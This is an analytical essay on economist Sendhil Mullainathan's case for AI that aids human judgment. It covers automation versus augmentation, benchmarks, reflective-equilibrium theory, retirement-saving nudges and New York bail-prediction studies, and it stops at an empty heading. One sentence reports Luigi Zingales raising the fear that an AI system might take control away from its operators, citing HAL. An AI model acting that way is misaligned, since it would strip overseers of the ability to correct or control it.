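# Sendhil Mullainathan on AI as an aid to human judgment

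## What Mullainathan argues and where he has said it

Sendhil Mullainathan is a behavioral economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Behavioral economists use psychology to explain why people's decisions differ from those of the fully rational agent in standard economic models. Since returning to MIT in 2024, Mullainathan has argued in interviews, lectures and papers that companies and researchers are building the wrong kind of artificial intelligence. He says they build systems that do what people already do, but the larger gains would come from systems that help people with what they find hard.

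Mullainathan took his doctorate at Harvard in 1998 and won a MacArthur grant in 2002, according to *The AI Economist* (Simison 2025), published in the International Monetary Fund's magazine. With the psychologist Eldar Shafir he wrote *Scarcity* (2013), on how a shortage of money or time uses up the attention people need to get out of it. He took up machine learning in 2012, when few people outside computer science cared about it, and a 2017 study of bail decisions was an early result. He now holds a joint post in economics and in electrical engineering and computer science. In spring 2025 he told the magazine MIT Spectrum that he had begun a third phase of work, on algorithms that benefit people directly. He said behavioral economists had learned a lot about human foibles, but their remedies were often "too wooden" for the situations people face.

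Most of his argument depends on two terms. *Automation* means building a system to do a task in place of the person who now does it. *Augmentation* means building a system that helps a person do a task better, or do something they could not do before. Software that reads X-rays so that a hospital can employ fewer radiologists is automation. Simison describes an example of augmentation from Mullainathan's own research. An algorithm compared the electrocardiograms of people who died of sudden cardiac arrest with similar-looking ones from people who did not, and found tiny differences that doctors had missed. A doctor with that tool could find patients who might need a pacemaker but would otherwise not have been flagged.

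Mullainathan describes augmentation as a "bicycle for the mind," Steve Jobs's phrase for a computer that amplifies human ability. The phrase goes back to a graphic in the March 1973 issue of *Scientific American* that compared how efficiently different animals move, in which a man on a bicycle was by far the most efficient. The rider still pedals and chooses the road. At MIT, Mullainathan leads The Bike Shop @ MIT, which aims to build tools of this sort. In one project, he, the MIT economist Ashesh Rambachan and partners in India are collecting thousands of examples of students' mathematics homework so that an algorithm can identify where each student goes wrong and give that diagnosis to the teacher, who still does the teaching.

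### The case against automation

Mullainathan thinks people can influence whether AI replaces them or aids them. He told the *Wall Street Journal* in April 2025, in remarks that MIT News reprinted, that there is "nothing intrinsic about machine learning or AI" that leads to automation. He had made the same point a month earlier in an interview with Leuzinger (2025) for the Swiss magazine *Schweizer Monat*, using social media as a warning. The platforms turned out badly, he said, even though the technology lets families on different continents talk face to face and nothing about it forced that result.

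He put the choice more starkly on 6 November 2025, in a lecture at the University of Wisconsin–Madison titled "We're Building the Wrong AI." He described one kind of AI that can do everything the smartest people can do, and another that can do what even they cannot. The first is less ambitious than it sounds, because "we already have things that can do what people can do — people," as he put it in a press report collected by UW–Madison. According to the lecture abstract published by his hosts, the La Follette School of Public Affairs, AI that matches people will add little to economic growth and may eliminate jobs, while AI that goes beyond them could raise growth rates a great deal and make people more productive.

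Automation adds so little, Mullainathan told Leuzinger, because it only lets people do more cheaply what they already do. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that reading scans makes up 5 percent of a hospital's costs, and software cuts that cost to zero. The hospital can treat about 5 percent more patients on the same budget, but it can't save anything more on scans. If an algorithm instead identifies which patients will respond to a tumor treatment, where doctors can now only guess, medicine can do something new, and later discoveries can build on it. Mullainathan made the same distinction again at an MIT forum on 12 May 2026. According to MIT SHASS's *Exploring the societal impacts of AI*, he said it was worth "differentiating productivity gains from things that actually drive long-term growth." He was more guarded about jobs. He expected a lot of restructuring, did not claim to know what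 form it would take, and called the period ahead one of "high variance."

The growth forecast is the weakest part of the argument. The hospital calculation works for a single task but much less well for a technology that spreads to new tasks every year, because a series of one-time savings is hard to distinguish from growth. And if research is one of the automated tasks, automation produces the discoveries that were supposed to come from the other kind of AI.

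Mullainathan also offers a simpler explanation, that the field prefers automation because it pays immediately. He told Leuzinger that the obsession was "pure economics" and called it "a very unambitious view of AI." The data for automation are also easier to get, as he found after co-founding Dandelion, a company meant to use AI for medical discovery. Automating a radiologist requires only the X-ray and what the radiologist said about it, but predicting what will happen to the patient requires the X-ray and years of follow-up records, which are held by health systems that are hard to work with. Dandelion had to form partnerships with several of them before it could get started.

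He also fears that the automation path will be hard to reverse. Dandelion's trouble suggests one way that could happen. If companies can sell products trained on radiologists' reports, few of them have a reason to assemble the follow-up records needed for discovery.

In a conversation from late 2023, reissued in Chicago Booth Review's *Can AI Even Be Regulated?* (2025), Mullainathan described AI development as a "free-for-all." He said that even if OpenAI behaved perfectly, others would go on building, because the cost of training a model was falling and open models were already good. This is in some tension with his talk of choice. If he was right, no single body can choose the direction of AI, and a society that wants augmentation needs a way to influence thousands of builders at once.

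He did suggest a rule in that conversation that might help favor augmentation. Regulators would leave the algorithm alone and make whoever uses it fully liable for what it does. A health system that offered patients a medical chatbot would be liable for its bad advice just as it is for a nurse's. Lawmakers could then grant deliberate exemptions, for instance to let algorithms read X-rays for people who have no access to a doctor. Mullainathan proposed the rule as a way to deal with harm, not to favor augmentation. Still, a hospital that is fully liable for an unsupervised mistake has a good reason to keep a doctor between the software and the patient.

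### The other risks he discusses

Most of the dangers Mullainathan raises come from what people do with AI. A dictatorship could build algorithms that read everything people say, censor it automatically and pick out people for the police to visit. In the Chicago conversation, he accepted a comparison with nuclear technology but argued that AI was harder to govern because training a model was getting cheaper, while enriching uranium is expensive. His other reason was that AI has uses nearly everywhere, whereas a bomb does its damage in one place.

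He said bluntly that researchers were understating the difficulty of alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend, and settling for "Band-Aids." He complained in part that people do not agree on what a well-behaved system would do. They disagree about offensive jokes and about photographs that might encourage eating disorders, and a company's nonprofit status does not settle such questions. He liked the idea of letting groups of citizens vote on particular design choices. After the interview, the program's co-host Luigi Zingales, not Mullainathan, raised the fear that an AI system might take control away from its operators, citing the computer HAL in *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

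He told Leuzinger about a slower danger, that AI can make people "dumber." He thought this had already started, with news sites publishing poor machine-written articles, readers reading less carefully, and demand for good writing falling. But he also said in the Chicago conversation that AI would make everyone better off, and that the purpose of governance was to make sure it did.

### Whether benchmarks favor replacement

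"Right now, the pinnacle of AI is algorithms that possess human capacities," Mullainathan said before the Wisconsin lecture, in the La Follette School of Public Affairs' *Hilldale lecturer Sendhil Mullainathan*. His complaint extends to benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare their systems. Developers get credit for matching people, so they aim to do that. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson had already named a similar worry the "Turing Trap."

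This description of the tests is mostly right. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (Kulveit, Leech and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers usually call a problem solved when the best system, working alone, beats a human baseline. It finds this pattern in tests of language and general knowledge and in games such as Go and StarCraft. Kulveit and colleagues would rather measure how much more a person achieves with the system than without it. They cite Bansal and colleagues (2021), who found that making a system as accurate as possible on its own can leave the human-AI team worse off, because people struggle to predict how a very complex model will behave.

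One of the most closely watched measures of AI progress has the same slant. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, tracks their "time horizon," which is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that a model completes half the time. METR (November 2026), in "AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure," put the best public models at up to 27 hours on its newer, harder tasks. The figure was about an hour in March 2025. Because the unit is human working time, a task that no person can finish has no length on the scale, so the electrocardiogram tool could save many lives without changing METR's figure.

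Solo tests persist largely because they take less time and work than team tests. To test a team, researchers have to get ethics approval, recruit and coordinate people, and measure what they do, and by then the developer may have a new model. Kulveit and colleagues therefore suggest keeping solo tests for quick screening, using simulated human partners during development, and bringing in real participants near release. They admit that simulated partners probably show too little of the bias, fatigue and variety of real users.

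It is much less clear that the tests decide what people end up with. Kulveit and colleagues mention figures from the AI company Anthropic, whose automatic classifier counted 52 percent of the tasks people bring to its models as augmentation, up from 47 percent in 2025. Anthropic competes hard on benchmarks that test models working alone. The classifier does not measure whether the help left anyone better off, so the figure is weak evidence, but it suggests that a system built to pass human tests can still serve as a bicycle for someone who wants one. There is also an exception among the tests themselves, because evaluators who check whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon are in effect measuring a human-AI team.

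### The objection from mathematics

On September 8, 2026, OpenAI became the first to publish a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, according to "Why would you ruin your career?" (Live Science, September 2026). The computer-checked proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. Credit is in dispute. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work by Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work.

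This is hard to reconcile with the Wisconsin lecture, in which Mullainathan said the field was failing to build AI that does what even the smartest people had not managed. An industry that scores its models on human tasks has produced such AI. That also weakens his reason for expecting automation to reach a limit. He told Leuzinger that an automated radiologist has limited value because current human understanding limits it. That is true of software that learns from radiologists' reports, but in mathematics a computer can check whether a proof holds, so a system can learn from the result without being limited by human understanding.

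In the lecture, Mullainathan conflates two questions: how capable a system is compared with people, and whether it works with a person or instead of one. He tends to assume that a system able to go beyond people will help somebody, but OpenAI's agents went beyond people and did the work in their place.

Twenty-five Fields medalists, including Terence Tao, have since in effect defended his position. In "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics" (September 2026), they accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but wrote that solving problems is only a proxy for the real goal, which is understanding. On this view, OpenAI automated the proxy, and a proof that nobody has understood leaves mathematicians no more able than before. A later proof looks more like a bicycle. Tao reported in "Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity..." (November 2026) that on November 20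 Buckmaster and Alpöge released a proof of the harder case, with no outside force, produced with heavy help from AI.

The medalists' reply works well for mathematics, where understanding is arguably the whole point. It works less well for medicine, the field Mullainathan talks about most, because a cancer patient wants a treatment that works, even if no doctor can explain it. Mullainathan also has not reserved the creative part of science for people. In *Science in the Age of Algorithms*, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025) expect algorithms to generate new ideas, reason, and form their own models of the world.

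The distinction between automation and augmentation is also unclear in ordinary work. The economist Avi Goldfarb argued on the Empiricrafting podcast that when the tasks in a job depend on one another, automating one may make the rest more valuable, so automating a task can augment the worker. Excel, Mullainathan's favorite piece of old software, fits this description. It took over the arithmetic that scribes once did and, by his account, made possible corporations too large for any number of scribes to keep books for.

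The claim is too broad, because aiming AI at human tasks has not kept it at the human level, at least where a computer can check the answer. The narrower point that a system can surpass people without making them more capable still holds.

### The job search and private information

Mullainathan most wants algorithms to help with decisions like which job a particular person should take, where nobody could draw up a standard of correctness like the one mathematicians have for proofs. In his example, an algorithm predicts where an applicant will get interviews, and the applicant knows which jobs and places they want.

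A made-up example shows why both the algorithm and the applicant are necessary. An applicant has time for one more application. A job in a distant city offers a 30 percent chance of an interview, and a job near home offers 10 percent. Because of an aging parent and a partner who cannot move, the applicant values an interview for the distant job at 2 and one for the job near home at 9. Multiplying chance by value gives 0.6 for the distant job and 0.9 for the one near home, so the applicant should apply near home. Software that only seeks the most interviews would apply to the distant job. An applicant without the algorithm's forecast might make the same choice after wrongly putting the chance near home at 5 percent, which lowers that job's score to 0.45. Seeing the forecast would correct this mistake.

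The parent and the partner are examples of *private information*, which is anything a decision-maker knows that is not in the algorithm's data. Preferences are the main case, though a doctor who notices that a patient looks frightened has private information too. An algorithm can learn a great deal from past applicants' records about whom employers call back, but almost nothing about what this applicant would give up to stay close to home.

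Mullainathan has used another argument for keeping a person in charge. In March 2025 he told Leuzinger that a model acting alone would produce garbage half the time, whereas a programmer who sifts through its suggestions can throw most of them away and still save time. That argument is much weaker now that models can finish long software tasks unaided. Private information, however, does not disappear when models improve, because a more accurate forecast of interviews still contains no information about the parent.

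It can shrink, however, because a chatbot can ask the applicant where they want to live and add the answer to its data. (Forecasts have a limit too, because if every applicant sees the same promising openings and applies to them, everyone's chances fall.) But the applicant cannot type in a preference they have not worked out yet, such as how much salary the shorter trip to a parent is worth. Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues want algorithms to help with that as well, by bringing people closer to "reflective equilibrium," the choice a person would make after fully considering the information available at the time.

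## The theory: helping people reach their own considered choices

Mullainathan developed the theory behind this aim with Jens Ludwig of the University of Chicago, Sophia Pink of the University of Pennsylvania and Rambachan. *Algorithms as A Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium* (2025), their chapter in *The Economics of Transformative AI*, starts from two facts that behavioral economics has struggled to account for together. People make mistakes, even on decisions that matter a great deal to them, and they also want different things. A policy that addresses only the mistakes pushes everyone in the same direction, while the mistakes go uncorrected if a policy considers only how people differ.

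Retirement saving is their main example. An employer who enrolls workers in a savings plan unless they opt out is using a *nudge*, a change in how a choice is presented that steers people toward one option without removing the others. Savings go up, but whether the workers are better off depends on where the money came from. Some may have run up credit card debt or made fewer trips to see an aging parent. Doing nothing also has a drawback, since more than half of Americans aged 60 to 79 in one survey wished they had saved more.

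### The error in a choice

Ludwig and colleagues write the mistake in a decision as

ε(X) = D(X) − D*(X)

D(X) is what a person actually chooses, where X is everything that bears on the choice, including the person's preferences. D*(X) is the considered choice, the one the same person would make at reflective equilibrium. A considered choice does not require foresight, so taking a job can be the right decision even if the company fails a year later.

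The term comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who used it in 1971 for moral judgment. In Rawls's account, a person goes back and forth between general principles and particular cases, revising each until they fit. Ludwig and colleagues extend the term to everyday decisions and judge only the resulting choice, regardless of how the person reached it.

Familiar ways of treating people's choices then amount to different assumptions about ε. Economists who rely on *revealed preference*, the idea that people's choices show what they want, assume the error is zero or too small to justify interfering. Someone who designs a nudge assumes that everyone errs in the same direction, or that most people do and the harm to the rest is acceptable. A recommender system, which offers people what similar people chose, works well only if those people's errors average out to zero.

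In an invented example, Ana, Ben and Carla each save 3 percent of their pay. After careful thought, Ben would save 6 percent, Carla 10 percent, and Ana 2 percent because she has expensive debts. Their employer then sets a default of 6 percent, and all three keep it.

| Worker | Considered rate | Error at 3% | Error at the 6% default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2% | +1 | +4 |
| Ben | 6% | −3 | 0 |
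| Carla | 10% | −7 | −4 |
| Average size of error | | 3.67 | 2.67 |

The default cuts the average error by one percentage point but quadruples Ana's. Changing the default from 6 percent would not fix this, because no other single rate would give these three people a smaller average error. A recommender system would do worse than the default, because it would base its suggestion on the 3 percent that all three were saving.

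Ana is free to opt out, as defenders of nudges can point out, but Ludwig and colleagues reply that people often go along with a default without thinking, or because it confuses them, so her staying in is weak evidence of what is good for her. They also distinguish their proposal from "precision nudging," which uses machine learning to find the nudge that works best on each person. An employer could use this method to target Ana precisely and still push her the wrong way.

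### What a thought partner would do

They propose algorithms that act as *thought partners*, which help people work out what to choose but leave the choice to them. Their model is a program in which a human gave the advice, described by Richard Thaler and Shlomo Benartzi in *Save More Tomorrow* (2004). Of the 315 employees approached, 286 agreed to discuss their retirement saving with a financial consultant. The consultant's software usually recommended saving the most the plan allowed, but the consultant had noticed that the average worker did nothing after hearing such a figure. So the consultant first asked how much more each person was willing to save, and capped the recommended increase at 5 percentage points for anyone unwilling to go further.

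Of those who met the consultant, 28 percent raised their savings at once. Another 56 percent agreed to save part of their future pay raises, starting with the next one, and the other 16 percent declined to save more. Those who joined the pay-raise plan raised their savings from 3.5 percent of income to 13.6 percent over 40 months.

A thought partner for the three invented workers would begin with similar questions. Ana would mention her debts and might cut her saving to 2 percent, Ben might go to 6 percent right away, and Carla might work up to 10 percent over several raises. Even if the advice left each of them 2 percentage points off, the average error would be smaller than under the default, though Ana would still have done better with no help.

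Save More Tomorrow is weaker support for the theory than it first appears. People chose when to save more and how much, but the reported results include nobody who decided to save less, so we can learn little from them about someone in Ana's position. Staying in the plan also took no effort. Eighty percent of participants were still in it at the fourth raise, but some of them may have stopped thinking about it. Thaler and Benartzi describe similar inertia in *Behavioral Economics and the Retirement Savings Crisis*. They point out that about three-quarters of automatic enrollment plans start people at 3 percent, and that many people accept that rate passively, although some would have picked a higher one if forced to choose. A higher savings rate also doesn't prove, by the theory's own standard, that anyone is better off.

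Algorithms can help before a decision, by narrowing the options, and after it, by filling in the forms. Ludwig and colleagues are more interested in the step between, when a person works out what each option is worth. Sometimes people only need help understanding the information in front of them. In New York City, 47 percent of people who received a summons for a low-level offense failed to appear in court. Researchers redesigned the form to put the time and place near the top, and the rate fell by 7 percentage points. Ludwig and colleagues gave the old form to a language model, which produced a clear summary in seconds.

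People also forecast badly. They underestimate how long projects take, and they buy more convertibles on hot days because they expect to keep feeling the way they do now. An algorithm can better predict what a decision depends on, such as the risk of losing a job before paying off a mortgage. The same argument appears in the bail research, applied to judges.

The remaining kind of help is warning people about psychological traps. In a classic experiment, students imagined running a company that had spent $9 million of a $10 million research budget on a plane invisible to radar before a competitor built a better and cheaper one. Eighty-five percent said they would spend the last million. When the question left out the money already spent, most said they would not. Ludwig and colleagues put the problem to GPT-4o, which advised ignoring the $9 million. They did not test whether students who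 saw that advice would follow it. The mistake is also described in textbooks, which makes it easier to recognize than the traps in a person's own life.

They think algorithms could also train people out of some of these errors, since training takes a lot of practice and software can provide it cheaply. As evidence that training can work, they cite Becoming a Man, a program in which young men in Chicago met weekly to talk through biases in their own lives. It cut arrests for violent crime by 45 to 50 percent in two randomized trials, and researchers later built a partly automated version for police officers.

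Such an adviser would also have to cope with firms that profit from confusion. A credit card offer may lead with 100,000 bonus points and bury a steep late fee. Regulators once made card companies disclose the monthly payment that would clear a balance in three years, but customers paid almost the same as before, perhaps because the companies put the figure on the statement and not where people paid the bill. A rule like that stays fixed while firms change their tactics. Ludwig and colleagues describe algorithms as "adaptive armor" because a customer can run each new offer through one, much as a spam filter screens each new message. They tried this on two sample card offers and got readable summaries that showed the fees. But spam filters have not ended spam, and if enough customers read offers through an algorithm, card companies will start writing offers to fool it.

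### When the data contain the mistakes

Building such an adviser takes more than feeding it records of what people do. *The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg et al., 2023), which Mullainathan co-wrote, describes an imaginary "smart pantry" that tracks what its owner eats and orders more of it. The owner loves Doritos and cannot resist an open bag, so they have always bought a few small ones. The pantry detects that the Doritos are gone and orders large bags, then more of them. It correctly predicts what the owner will eat, but its orders leave the owner worse off.

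The authors call this an *inversion problem*. The builder wants to know something about a person's mind, such as a preference, but has data only on behavior and must work backward from it. In the error formula, the data show D, but the builder wants D*. More data will average away random slips, but if the error is systematic, a larger sample only produces a more precise estimate of the wrong answer.

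The same thing happens when algorithms learn from experts. Radiologists may make up to 25 percent more errors at the end of a shift than at the start, yet Kleinberg et al. knew of no medical algorithm that took fatigue into account, and most developers did not record how long the radiologist had been working. An audit of Facebook found that the feed ranked posts by friends of another race lower, although users said they valued those posts equally. Facebook's friend suggestions, which people consider more deliberately than posts in the feed, did not show this pattern.

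That difference offers a partial solution. Reading an article to the end takes more deliberation than clicking on it, so when the two differ, clicks are probably a poor guide to what people want. A company can also survey a small sample of users about their considered preferences and apply what it learns to similar users. Going further would require quantitative findings from psychology. Psychologists know that a doctor tends to expect a negative case after a run of positive ones, but an algorithm can correct for this only if its designers know how much the doctor's expectations shift after three positive cases, or six.

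The authors admit in a note that nobody can hope to measure true preferences, "whatever that may even mean." This is awkward for the later theory, which defines a mistake as the distance from a considered choice (D*), because the size of a mistake can't be measured if D* can't be.

An algorithm could avoid some of the guesswork by talking with the person. Current tools often make this difficult. *A Better Way to Think About AI* (The Atlantic, 2025) gives the example of CheXpert, software for reading chest X-rays. When CheXpert disagreed with a radiologist, the doctor could only accept its best guess or ignore it. Two colleagues could have discussed the disagreement, and might have reached a diagnosis that neither had thought of. Ludwig and colleagues consider an even harder case, a mother choosing a school for her child. She has several aims, may leave an important one unsaid, and may be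 wrong about what she wants.

### Stubbornness, agency and control

Ludwig and colleagues suggest measuring *decision stability* to find out whether an algorithm has brought people closer to their considered choices. Researchers would show a small random sample of users other suggestions, or the same options framed differently. A user who still makes the same choice is probably at reflective equilibrium. The authors call the test imperfect and would rely on it only in some circumstances.

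The problem with this test is that a choice can be stable for bad reasons. A worker who throws away every letter about the savings plan would pass easily, and so would one who made up their mind years ago and resents advice. Someone who has thought hard about two nearly equal jobs might fail, because a slight push could change their choice. A better test would change the facts as well as the framing, so that stubborn people would fail it as well as suggestible ones. A considered choice should probably change if Ben's employer begins matching contributions, but it should not change if the employer only prints the form in a different color.

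The authors also accept that an algorithm could do "some (or much!)" of the reflecting, and they describe a tradeoff between saving mental effort and the benefits of agency. If Ana answers a few questions, accepts 2 percent and forgets about it, her error under the formula is zero. But Ludwig and colleagues give a practical reason for her to understand more, because a worker who doesn't realize that money is going into savings may borrow to cover the gap at the end of the month.

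That reason protects Ana's understanding of a particular decision but not her ability to make the next one. After twenty years of good advice, she might have no idea how to judge bad advice. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who developed the idea of nudges with Thaler, is less worried about this. In *Liberal AI* (2026), he argues that AI "choice engines" can correct people's biases and still preserve their autonomy. *Brave New Nudge*, the Cosmos Institute's reply to that paper, holds that the greatest danger of a choice engine "is that it works." The worry is especially serious for Mullainathan because he fears that AI is making people "dumber." The error formula scores one decision at a time, so it would not measure a decline in people's ability to make decisions.

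It also matters who runs the adviser. Sunstein (2024), in *Choice engines and paternalistic AI*, warned that self-interested parties could use such systems to exploit the ignorance and bias the systems are meant to correct. A bank that owned Ana's adviser would know about her debts and could sell her another loan. Ludwig and colleagues list remaining work on measurement and psychology but not on ownership. Their stability test might be more useful for this problem than for its original purpose. If an independent auditor showed a sample of the bank's customers a rival's advice and many of them changed their minds, the bank would need to explain its own advice.

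### The dispute over automation and augmentation

An adviser that does all the reflecting has automated the decision, even if a person still clicks "accept." Economists have had a similar argument about work. In *The Turing Trap*, Brynjolfsson (2022) argues that the distinction between automation and augmentation matters mainly because of power. People a business cannot do without can insist on a share of what it earns. If machines replace them, any income they still receive depends on the decisions of those who control the machines, and they have little leverage over those decisions. This is a trap because people who lose their power then have no way to get it back.

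Brynjolfsson also makes a version of Mullainathan's growth argument. If an inventor had automated every job in ancient Greece, the Greeks would have had plenty of leisure, clay pots and horse-drawn carts, but nothing like modern medicine. He thinks businesses automate too much, partly because it is simpler to swap a machine into an existing task than to redesign the work. Tax policy also encourages them to automate, since the top US federal rate in 2021 was 37 percent on wages but 20 percent on long-term capital gains.

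Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Goldfarb answered him in 2023, in Brookings' *The Turing Transformation*. They argue that automating one person's task can augment somebody else. London taxi drivers used to have an advantage over other drivers because they had spent three or four years memorizing the map of the city. Phones now give everyone that map. Taxi drivers' wages fell, but people who could drive and had never learned the streets could enter the trade. In their model, a job combines a rare skill with a common one, and software that takes over the rare skill opens the job to everyone who has the common one, which makes pay more equal. This result depends on many people having the common skill but not the rare one. If every worker already has the rare skill, the same software can lower wages.

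They add that augmentation has often worsened inequality. Computers and the internet, which do things people cannot, helped educated workers most and displaced clerks and bookkeepers. This is a problem for Mullainathan, who has praised Excel.

On wages, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb make the stronger argument, because we can't tell who gains from a technology just by labeling it "automation". Brynjolfsson grants that most technologies have elements of both automation and augmentation, and that much depends on how people deploy them. But his point about power still holds, since the three economists concede that the owners of AI might have enough market power to keep the gains, leaving even the newly qualified workers no better off.

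Two years later they turned to the abilities that gain value as tools improve. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025), in *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*, picture a person improving a piece of work in rounds. In each round the person spots a possible improvement with probability γ, which the authors call *opportunity judgment*, and carrying it out yields a net benefit M. The work stops the first time nothing comes to mind. In the simplest version, its expected value is

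V = γM / (1 − γ)

In an example with invented numbers, one designer spots an improvement half the time and another does so 80 percent of the time. New software raises M from 1 to 1.5. The value of the first designer's work rises from 1 to 1.5, and the second's from 4 to 6, so the software is worth four times as much to the designer who is better at noticing what to do next. Skill at carrying out the work loses value, because the software does more of it. If workers differ enough in that skill, better tools at first narrow the gaps in pay and later widen them, as differences in judgment start to matter more than differences in execution.

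The model also implies that better tools can make full automation less attractive, because they make human judgment more productive while an automated system has only the judgment its builders gave it in advance. But an AI system that finishes a long software task has to change course when an approach fails, so its builders did not fix all of its judgment in advance. If machine judgment improves along with the tools, the conclusion no longer follows.

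Another ability, *payoff judgment*, is knowing what to do once the facts are in, such as which treatment to give after a diagnosis. It is the closest thing in the model to what Ana or the job applicant contributes. A tool does not always make it more valuable, because people try less hard when they have help. If a doctor with diagnostic software relaxes so much that the final diagnoses get worse, knowing the right treatment for each disease is worth less than before. Agrawal and colleagues show that payoff judgment and the tool make each other more valuable only when the person and the tool together succeed more often than the person did alone.

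## Evidence from records of past decisions

The case for algorithmic help depends on people making mistakes without it. Mullainathan's best-known evidence that they do comes from bail hearings, where mistakes are easier to measure than in retirement saving because the law specifies what judges must predict.

### Bail decisions in New York

Within 48 hours of an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. New York State law requires judges to consider only the risk that the defendant will fail to appear in court. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju, Ludwig, Mullainathan and a fifth colleague trained an algorithm to predict that risk from facts such as the charge and the defendant's criminal record. According to Simison, their data covered more than 700,000 people arrested in New York City between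 2008 and 2013.

Judges ranked defendants badly by risk. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024) recount in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Algorithms* that judges jailed about 10 percent of the people who posed almost no risk and released nearly half of those whose risk was as high as four in five. Ludwig told Simison that judges fall for the gambler's fallacy and, after four high-risk defendants in a row, tend to release the fifth, whatever that person's risk.

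An algorithm that ranked defendants by predicted risk could jail the same number of people but choose riskier ones. In one simulation, Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that such an algorithm could cut crime by up to 24.7 percent without jailing more people, or cut the number of people in jail by up to 41.9 percent with no more crime. A city could also choose part of each gain, but not both in full. "Crime" here means missed court dates, which the algorithm was predicting, but violent crime and every other category the researchers checked also fell in the simulations.

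Testing an algorithm against judges is difficult because the records show whether a defendant came back to court only if the judge released them. Nobody learns what the jailed defendants would have done. This is the *selective labels* problem, a "label" being the outcome that an algorithm learns to predict. Researchers can't safely assume that jailed defendants would have acted like similar defendants who went free. Two men of the same age may face the same charge, but the judge may have jailed one of them because he shouted that he was leaving town, which no database recorded.

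Kleinberg and colleagues found a way around part of the problem. Cases reach New York judges more or less at random, so each judge sees a similar mix of defendants. Yet the most lenient fifth of judges released defendants at a rate nearly 25 percentage points higher than the strictest fifth. In an invented example, a lenient judge and a strict judge each hear 1,000 cases, and the lenient one releases 900 people while the strict one releases 800. The researchers start with the lenient judge's 900, because the records show what all of them did after release, and treat as jailed the 100 the algorithm rates riskiest.

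| Who decides | Released | Missed court |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient judge | 900 | 135 |
| Strict judge | 800 | 112 |
| Lenient judge, then algorithm | 800 | 90 |

In the last two rows, the same number of people are released from similar caseloads, but 22 fewer of them miss court when the algorithm chooses which additional people to jail. Ludwig and Mullainathan (2021) write in *Fragile Algorithms and Fallible Decision-Makers* that real comparisons of this kind confirm that algorithms predict risk much more accurately than judges.

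However, the method tests only what happens when an algorithm jails people whom a lenient judge released. A rule that jails 42 percent fewer people would also release many defendants whom judges had jailed, and researchers can only estimate how those people would have behaved. The comparison between judges is therefore firmer evidence than either of the percentages that people usually quote.

Judges may also have aims that the algorithm ignores. A judge might be lenient with a teenager, or with a parent who has nobody to look after the children, even knowing that the person might not come back to court. Kleinberg and colleagues checked several other outcomes a judge might care about, including rearrest, violence and racial disparity, and the algorithm did better on those too. But no such list can be complete, so the UChicago Crime Lab (2024), a research center that Ludwig runs, separates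 judges' preferences from what it calls a "systematic prediction mistake," which is misjudging how likely a group of defendants is to miss court.

Rambachan later looked for such mistakes in 758,027 New York decisions. He estimated that at least 20 percent of judges make them, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*. The article wrongly treats this share of judges as a gain in accuracy. The estimate is also more cautious than the simulations, because it leaves open whether the other judges were mistaken or had reasons missing from the data.

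An older study avoided this difficulty by asking judges for their predictions. In 1977 and 1978, judges in Essex County, New Jersey, wrote down how likely each of 960 defendants was to reoffend. Ludwig and Mullainathan report that the correlation between these predictions and what had happened 20 years later was about 0.2, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Twenty years is a long time to forecast, but judges still have to guess when they sentence someone.

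### A simulation of replacement

In the bail simulation, the algorithm ranks the defendants without the judge. This is what Mullainathan means by automation, which he argues against. The 24.7 percent figure measures how much judges lose by ranking defendants as they do, so it supports his account of human error. It doesn't show that judges would do better with an algorithm's help, which is his remedy.

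He and his co-authors acknowledged in 2024 that past records can't show whether judges will follow an algorithm's advice (Ludwig et al.). They therefore assumed that judges using one would achieve a quarter of the simulated benefit. About 20,000 New York defendants a year were still eligible for bail hearings, and they assumed that judges would jail half of them. A 40 percent cut would avoid 4,000 of those 10,000 detentions, and a quarter of that is 1,000. Jail costs the city $1,500 per prisoner per day, but only about a fifth of that is saved when one prisoner leaves, so avoiding a 115-day stay would save about $34,500. Avoiding 1,000 such stays would save $34.5 million a year.

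As long as the software costs less than that, the city saves money and the public gets the benefits for free. The authors wanted this to justify more research and careful evaluation, not immediate adoption. They thought a quarter was conservative, but it is still an assumption. If judges ignored the advice, there would be no benefit, and if they followed it mainly when it was to jail someone, more people might be jailed.

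In 2021, Ludwig and Mullainathan gave a reason to keep the judge even if the algorithm ranks defendants better. They said the algorithm has a "longer" dataset, because it has learned from far more cases than any judge will hear, but the judge has a "wider" one, which includes things about the defendant that are visible in the courtroom but not recorded in the file. This is again private information, and it can make a judge's decisions worse as well as better.

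Ludwig and Mullainathan described two extremes. In one, whenever the judge *overrides* the algorithm, meaning decides against its recommendation, the judge's extra information justifies it, and an algorithm with the same information would have agreed. This judge should override the algorithm whenever the two disagree. In the other, the judge always draws the wrong conclusion from what they see, and the algorithm is right despite knowing less, so the judge should never override it. Real judges presumably fall somewhere in between, and Ludwig and Mullainathan said that nobody had yet worked out how to tell them when to trust themselves.

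The same paper bluntly criticizes algorithms that courts and prisons had already bought. One review of 19 risk tools for correctional facilities rated their accuracy "moderate at best." COMPAS, a well-known tool for predicting reoffending, seems to rely largely on human judgment and not to use machine learning at all. Agencies often use predictions of who will commit crimes to decide who gets a place in a social program, when they should be asking whom the program would help. Ludwig and Mullainathan blame these failures on the builders and on a market in which buyers can't judge what they are getting. In 2021, unlike drug companies, sellers of risk tools did not have to run trials before putting their products on the market.

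If results depend as heavily on how people build an algorithm as this defense claims, then the bail study, a careful simulation by five researchers, is weak evidence of what a typical county would get from a vendor.

### Patterns that experts had missed

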